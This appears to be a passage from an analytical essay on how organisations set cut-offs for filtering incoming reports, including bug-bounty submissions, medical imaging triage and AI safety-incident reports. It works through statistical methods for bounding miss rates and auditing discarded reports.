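Many organisations set the number of reviewers first, and the number of reports those reviewers can read then determines the cut-off. The table shows this for a team that can do 1,000 one-hour reviews a month and uses a filter with a d′ of 2, when 2% of reports are true.

| Reports a month | True reports | True reports read | True reports left unread | Miss rate |
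|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 148 | 52 | 26% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 237 | 163 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 547 | 1,453 | 73% |

The last row shows Ellis's situation, in which true and false reports have both grown tenfold. The team sees almost four times as many true reports as before, so its work probably looks more successful than ever, but the number of true reports it loses has grown from 52 to about 1,450.

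A fixed budget also implies a value for L, the loss from a miss. Managers can calculate it by rearranging the cost rule to L = r / (sp), where p is the chance that a report right at the cut-off is true. In the first row, p is 4%, so the organisation is acting as if a miss loses 28 hours. In the last row, p is one in three, and the implied loss is about three hours. Managers who believe that a miss loses 200 hours have a good argument for hiring.

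Reviewing a report costs more than producing one. Stenberg, who leads the curl project, quotes a calculation by the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

Some organisations have responded by changing which reports they receive. GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Ellis thinks limiting who may report is acceptable to buy time but wrong in the long run, because a vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it. Such limits also create false negatives that no audit can count, because an auditor can sample only the reports that the organisation received and discarded.

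Microsoft has chosen a milder approach. Since 20 October, it has rated every report as Complete or Not Complete, and complete ones may earn more (Microsoft, 2026). A complete report needs clear steps to reproduce the problem, a reliable and minimal demonstration, and a technical analysis that gives the root cause as far as possible. This moves work from the reviewer to the sender. If it cut the average review from an hour to 20 minutes, the threshold in the cost rule would fall from 0.56% to 0.19%, and the same staff could read three times as many reports. Microsoft still judges severity separately, so someone who reports a real flaw poorly should earn less, but Microsoft should still learn of the flaw.

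### Ranking instead of discarding

A team with fixed hours can also rank the reports and read from the top. If the volume of reports never changes and the team reads the same number as it would with a cut-off, it will miss the same true reports.

Ranking reports by score works better than a fixed cut-off when volume varies. Suppose the team with 1,000 hours uses the cut-off that suits 10,000 reports a month, but gets 5,000 one month and 15,000 the next. In the quiet month the filter passes only 500 reports, so the team leaves half its hours unused and misses 26% of the true reports. It would miss 13% if it read the 1,000 highest-scoring reports instead. In the busy month the filter passes 1,500 reports, and the team can read only 1,000 of them. It would miss 51% of the true reports if it read them in order of arrival, compared with 34% if it read the 1,000 highest-scoring ones.

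Ranked reports also stay open, so a second report of the same problem, or the first sign of an attack, can move an old one up. The main danger is that nobody takes responsibility for the bottom of the list. A report at position 9,000 still appears to be awaiting review, so its sender has less reason to appeal or go elsewhere than if it had been closed. Meta's 48-hour limit on user reports turned this kind of queue into a filter. An organisation that ranks reports should therefore publish how far down the list its reviewers usually get, and count everything below that point as discarded when it calculates its miss rate.

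### Fixing the miss rate first

Some organisations would rather not put a number on the harm of a miss, especially a missed cancer or dangerous AI agent. They can instead set the highest miss rate they will accept and discard as many reports as that limit allows. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test under such a limit is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, so the limit only changes where the cut-off goes.

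The likelihood ratio is rarely known exactly, so in practice an organisation sets the cut-off from examples. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the filter misses at most 5% of true reports. It would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 200 recent true reports that nobody used to build or adjust the filter. They must include reports that the filter would discard.
2. Score all 200 and sort them from lowest to highest.
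3. Put the cut-off at the fifth-lowest score, so that the filter discards four of the 200.

The choice of the fifth-lowest score is based on the binomial distribution. If the real miss rate at some cut-off were 5%, about ten of the 200 true reports should fall below it, and the chance of four or fewer doing so is only 2.6%. The chance of five or fewer is 6.2%, which is too high for 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that the real miss rate is below 5%, the organisation therefore needs an observed miss rate of no more than 2%. With fewer than 59 true reports, it can't reach that confidence even if the filter discards none of them. A limit of 2% needs at least 149 true reports, and a limit of 1% needs 299.

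Conformal risk control is a newer method with a weaker guarantee. It uses the highest cut-off for which (m + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the chosen limit, where m is the number of true reports below the cut-off and n is the number in the collection. With 200 reports and a limit of 5%, m can be nine. The method guarantees that the next true report has at most a 5% chance of falling below the cut-off, averaged over all the collections of 200 that the organisation might have drawn. For the one collection it did draw, the real miss rate has a 45% chance of being above 5%, compared with 2.6% for the first method. In exchange, the filter discards more reports, and the method also works when some misses count more than others. For example, an organisation could count a missed critical flaw as 1 and a missed minor one as 0.1, and limit the average per true report.

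Both methods assume exchangeability, which means that the collected true reports are like a random draw from a pool of all true reports, collected and future. A new kind of attack breaks this assumption. So does collecting only reports that an earlier filter passed, which are the easiest to gather. The guarantee also covers only reports whose reference verdict is "true".

Neither method limits the reviewers' workload, because both set the cut-off from true reports alone. When more junk reports arrive, the cut-off doesn't change and the reviewers do all the extra work. With a d′ of 2 and a 5% limit on misses, a queue in which 0.1% of reports are true would need about 380 reviews for every true report passed. If a miss is equivalent to 200 hours of work, those reviews take more time than the true report is worth. An organisation willing to do that many reviews probably values a miss at more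 than 200 hours.

### Guaranteed and locked cut-offs on new patients

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, tried to build the limit into the filter's training. Their model dismisses mammograms without a radiologist reading them. After each pass through the training data, the method recalculates a provisional cut-off, then penalises the model for every image of a cancer that scores below or just above it. After training, they use a fifth of the cases to set the final cut-off, aiming to find 98% of cancers, and the rest to test it.

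| Trained on | Tested on | Examinations dismissed at the 98% target |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland | Newfoundland | 19.7% |
| US and Australian data | US and Australian data | 14.3% |
| US and Australian data | Newfoundland | 13.0% |

These savings are small compared with the 68% of examinations that Transpara could have removed in Norway while losing 1.4% of the cancers that radiologists had found. The likely reason is the weak model rather than the strict target. Its AUC was only about 0.72, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, and a filter with that separation can safely dismiss very little. Still, the training method doubled the share dismissed on the US and Australian data, from 7.0% with ordinary training to 14.3%, although the AUC was slightly lower. It improved the low end of the scores, which is the only part that matters for dismissal.

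The Newfoundland data also show that a cut-off based on few cases is unreliable. The cut-off was set on a fifth of the data, which held about 30 cancers, so a 98% target meant missing none of them. With ordinary training, a cut-off chosen this way still missed more than 2% of the cancers in the test. The improved model's results imply that it missed one of 119, which is excellent but still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5%.

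Shafie and colleagues also attach a certificate to each result, which puts an upper limit on the false omission rate, the share of dismissed women who had cancer. For the best Newfoundland model, the limit is 0.70% with 99% confidence. The model dismissed about 950 women, so 0.70% would be six or seven women, or nearly 6% of the 119 with cancer.

Shafie and colleagues used the same model on both datasets but chose a new cut-off for the second from Newfoundland cases, because scores may be distributed differently in a new population. They didn't test how the old cut-off would have performed there. A hospital using their method would need its own collection of confirmed cancers to choose a cut-off before it could dismiss any reports.

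In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested BRAVE, a model that examines images of breast tissue. They set its cut-offs on past cases and then applied them unchanged to new cases at three centres. For biopsies, BRAVE excluded 76.9% of the negative cases from review, with a negative predictive value (the share of exclusions that were right) of 0.953, so about one excluded case in 21 was malignant. For tissue examined during operations, it excluded 70.1% of negative cases, and about one exclusion in 37 was wrong.

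BRAVE's AUC for detecting malignancy had been 1.000 on past biopsies in the internal test. With such scores, a well-placed cut-off would exclude nearly every negative case and almost no positive ones. The new cases must have been harder or scored differently, and a hospital could not have predicted one error in 21 from the earlier results.

BRAVE missed about 4% of the malignant cases if half of the biopsies were malignant, and about 15% if a fifth were. Under the cost rule, the exclusions seem unsafe, although Xu and colleagues describe them as safe. If pathologists recognise 90% of malignant cases, reading all of the excluded biopsies is worthwhile whenever avoiding a missed cancer is worth more than about 24 readings. It almost certainly is, unless another test would soon have caught the cancer anyway.

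### Different cut-offs for different reports

A single cut-off treats all true reports as equally valuable. If the filter can estimate both how likely a problem is and how serious it would be, the organisation can add up the expected losses and pass the report when s times the total exceeds r. Suppose the organisation loses 2,000 hours if it misses a critical flaw and 20 if it misses a minor one. A report with a 0.2% chance of being critical and a 1% chance of being minor has an expected loss of 4.2 hours, so it is well worth an hour's review. A report with no chance of being critical and a 3% chance of being minor has an expected loss of 0.6 hours, so the filter should discard it, even though it is more than twice as likely to be true as the first.

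A single cut-off can produce different miss rates for serious and minor cases. *Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) describes a system that marks possible nodules on lung scans for people to check. On scans from five Chinese centres, the system missed 15.2% of benign nodules but only 5.8% of malignant ones, mainly because it tended to overlook very small nodules. A combined miss rate would therefore overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, as it did at the Kentucky registry, where all four confirmed misses in the reread sample were rare conditions. An organisation should therefore measure the miss rate for its most serious reports separately.

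Categories may also need their own cut-offs, as Elastic found with cross-site scripting. But a 5% guarantee needs at least 59 true reports in each category, so ten categories need at least 590. Few organisations will have 59 true reports of their rarest problems, which are often the ones they most want to hear about. The simplest solution is to let the filter discard reports only in categories with enough true reports, and have people review the rest.

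People don't have to give every report the same attention either. Tushar and Lo's system sorts its findings into three levels of confidence, and a filter for reports could set aside a middle band for a quick look. Suppose a quick look takes five minutes, sends 70% of true reports on to a full review and wrongly sends on 10% of false ones. Using the earlier figures, a full review gains 180p − 1 hours on average, where p is again the probability that the report is true, and a quick look gains about 125p − 0.18 hours. The quick look is worth doing when p is above about 0.15%, and a full review is better when p is above about 1.5%. Reports with p between 0.15% and 0.56%, which the simple rule would discard, would now get a quick look.

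### When the incoming reports change

The open-source project curl shows how quickly a good cut-off can become a bad one. Its maintainers received so many worthless AI-written reports, with invented functions and crashes that never happened, that they stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. Reports then returned in large numbers, but Stenberg says their quality is now high and the share of junk stays low. Better AI models are probably the main reason, although ending the bounty also removed the incentive to send junk.

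Suppose the share of true reports in such a queue rises from 2% to 20%. If a filter with a d′ of 2 kept its old cut-off, its miss rate would stay at 5%, so a dashboard tracking that rate would show nothing wrong. But for every 10,000 reports it screened, the filter would discard about 100 true ones instead of 10. The best cut-off for the new share would reduce that to about four.

If only the prevalence has changed, the organisation can correct the filter's probabilities without retraining it, by multiplying each report's odds of being true by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A rise in prevalence from 2% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 12. A report that had a 0.3% chance of being true, and belonged in the discard pile, now has a chance of about 3.6% and should get a full review. Filters that have the old prevalence written into their instructions need the same correction. Elastic's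 model, for example, is given historical acceptance rates for each category, which go out of date whenever the senders get better tools.

Often the reports change too, and then no formula is enough. A filter tuned on curl's older reports could have learned to treat polished, overly polite prose as a sign of junk. True reports are now often polished as well, so the filter would score them too low, and d′ would fall. This drop would show up only in newly labelled reports.

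Review time and the harm from a missed bug may also have changed. Stenberg writes that each report takes hours to days to assess, that better reports take longer, and that new findings tend to be less serious. If a review takes eight hours instead of one, the threshold rises from 0.56% to 4.4%, and it rises further if the average miss does less harm. For curl, higher prevalence is a reason to read more of the reports, while slower reviews and less serious bugs are reasons to read fewer. A project that adjusted for only one of these changes could easily move its cut-off in the wrong direction.

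### A worked design for a safety-report queue

Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports a month that its AI products did something dangerous, and about 200 of them are true. A full review of one report takes an hour, and reviewers recognise 90% of the true reports they review. One true report in ten is severe, and missing it does harm equivalent to 1,100 hours of review. Missing any other true report does harm equivalent to 100 hours, so the average is 200. The company's filter has a d′ of 3 but can't distinguish severe reports from other true ones.

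The cost rule alone would give a threshold of 0.56%, with about 1,590 hours of reviews and five true reports discarded each month. Adding the five-minute look from above gives three bands:

| Chance that the report is true | Treatment | Reports a month | True reports among them | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15% | Discard | 7,180 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.15% to 1.5% | Five-minute look | 1,840 | 9.3 | 340, including full reviews of those sent on |
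| Above 1.5% | Full review | 980 | 189 | 980 |

This takes about 1,320 hours. The filter discards fewer than two true reports, and the quick look misses about three more. Reviewers miss about 20 during the full reviews, so the company would gain much more from better reviewers than from a lower cut-off. If reviewers recognised 95% of the true reports at this stage instead of 90%, they would find about ten more a month.

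Before switching the filter on, the company scores 200 true reports from a time when people read every report. The lower cut-off should discard about two of them. If it discards four or fewer, the company can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of true reports. If it discards more, the company lowers the cut-off to the fifth-lowest of the 200 scores and accepts that people will have more reports to read. Reports in any category with fewer than 59 past true reports go to a person regardless of score.

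Each month, auditors read 720 randomly chosen discards, which takes about 60 hours at five minutes each. Over three months, they read 2,160 of about 21,500 discards. If they find no true reports, and would have recognised any they read, the filter has probably discarded no more than about 30 of the quarter's 600 true reports, or 5%. If they would have recognised only 70%, as in the quick look, the limit is about 7%. The company also plants 20 known true reports a month to test the whole route from the filter to the reviewers' queue.

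If the filter works as designed, the quarter's sample should contain about 0.5 true reports on average, and the chance of three or more is less than 2%. Finding three or more would be a good reason to stop discarding reports automatically until the company has labelled new reports and reset the cut-off. The company should do the same after any change to the model or the prompt, and whenever the share of reports reaching people moves well away from the expected 28%.

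Ten reviewers working 150 hours each have 1,500 hours a month, of which about 120 remain after the reviews and the audit. They spend the remaining hours on the highest-scoring discards, reviewing about 1,400 more reports at five minutes each. They keep these results separate from the random sample, because reports chosen for their high scores would make the discard pile look worse than it is.
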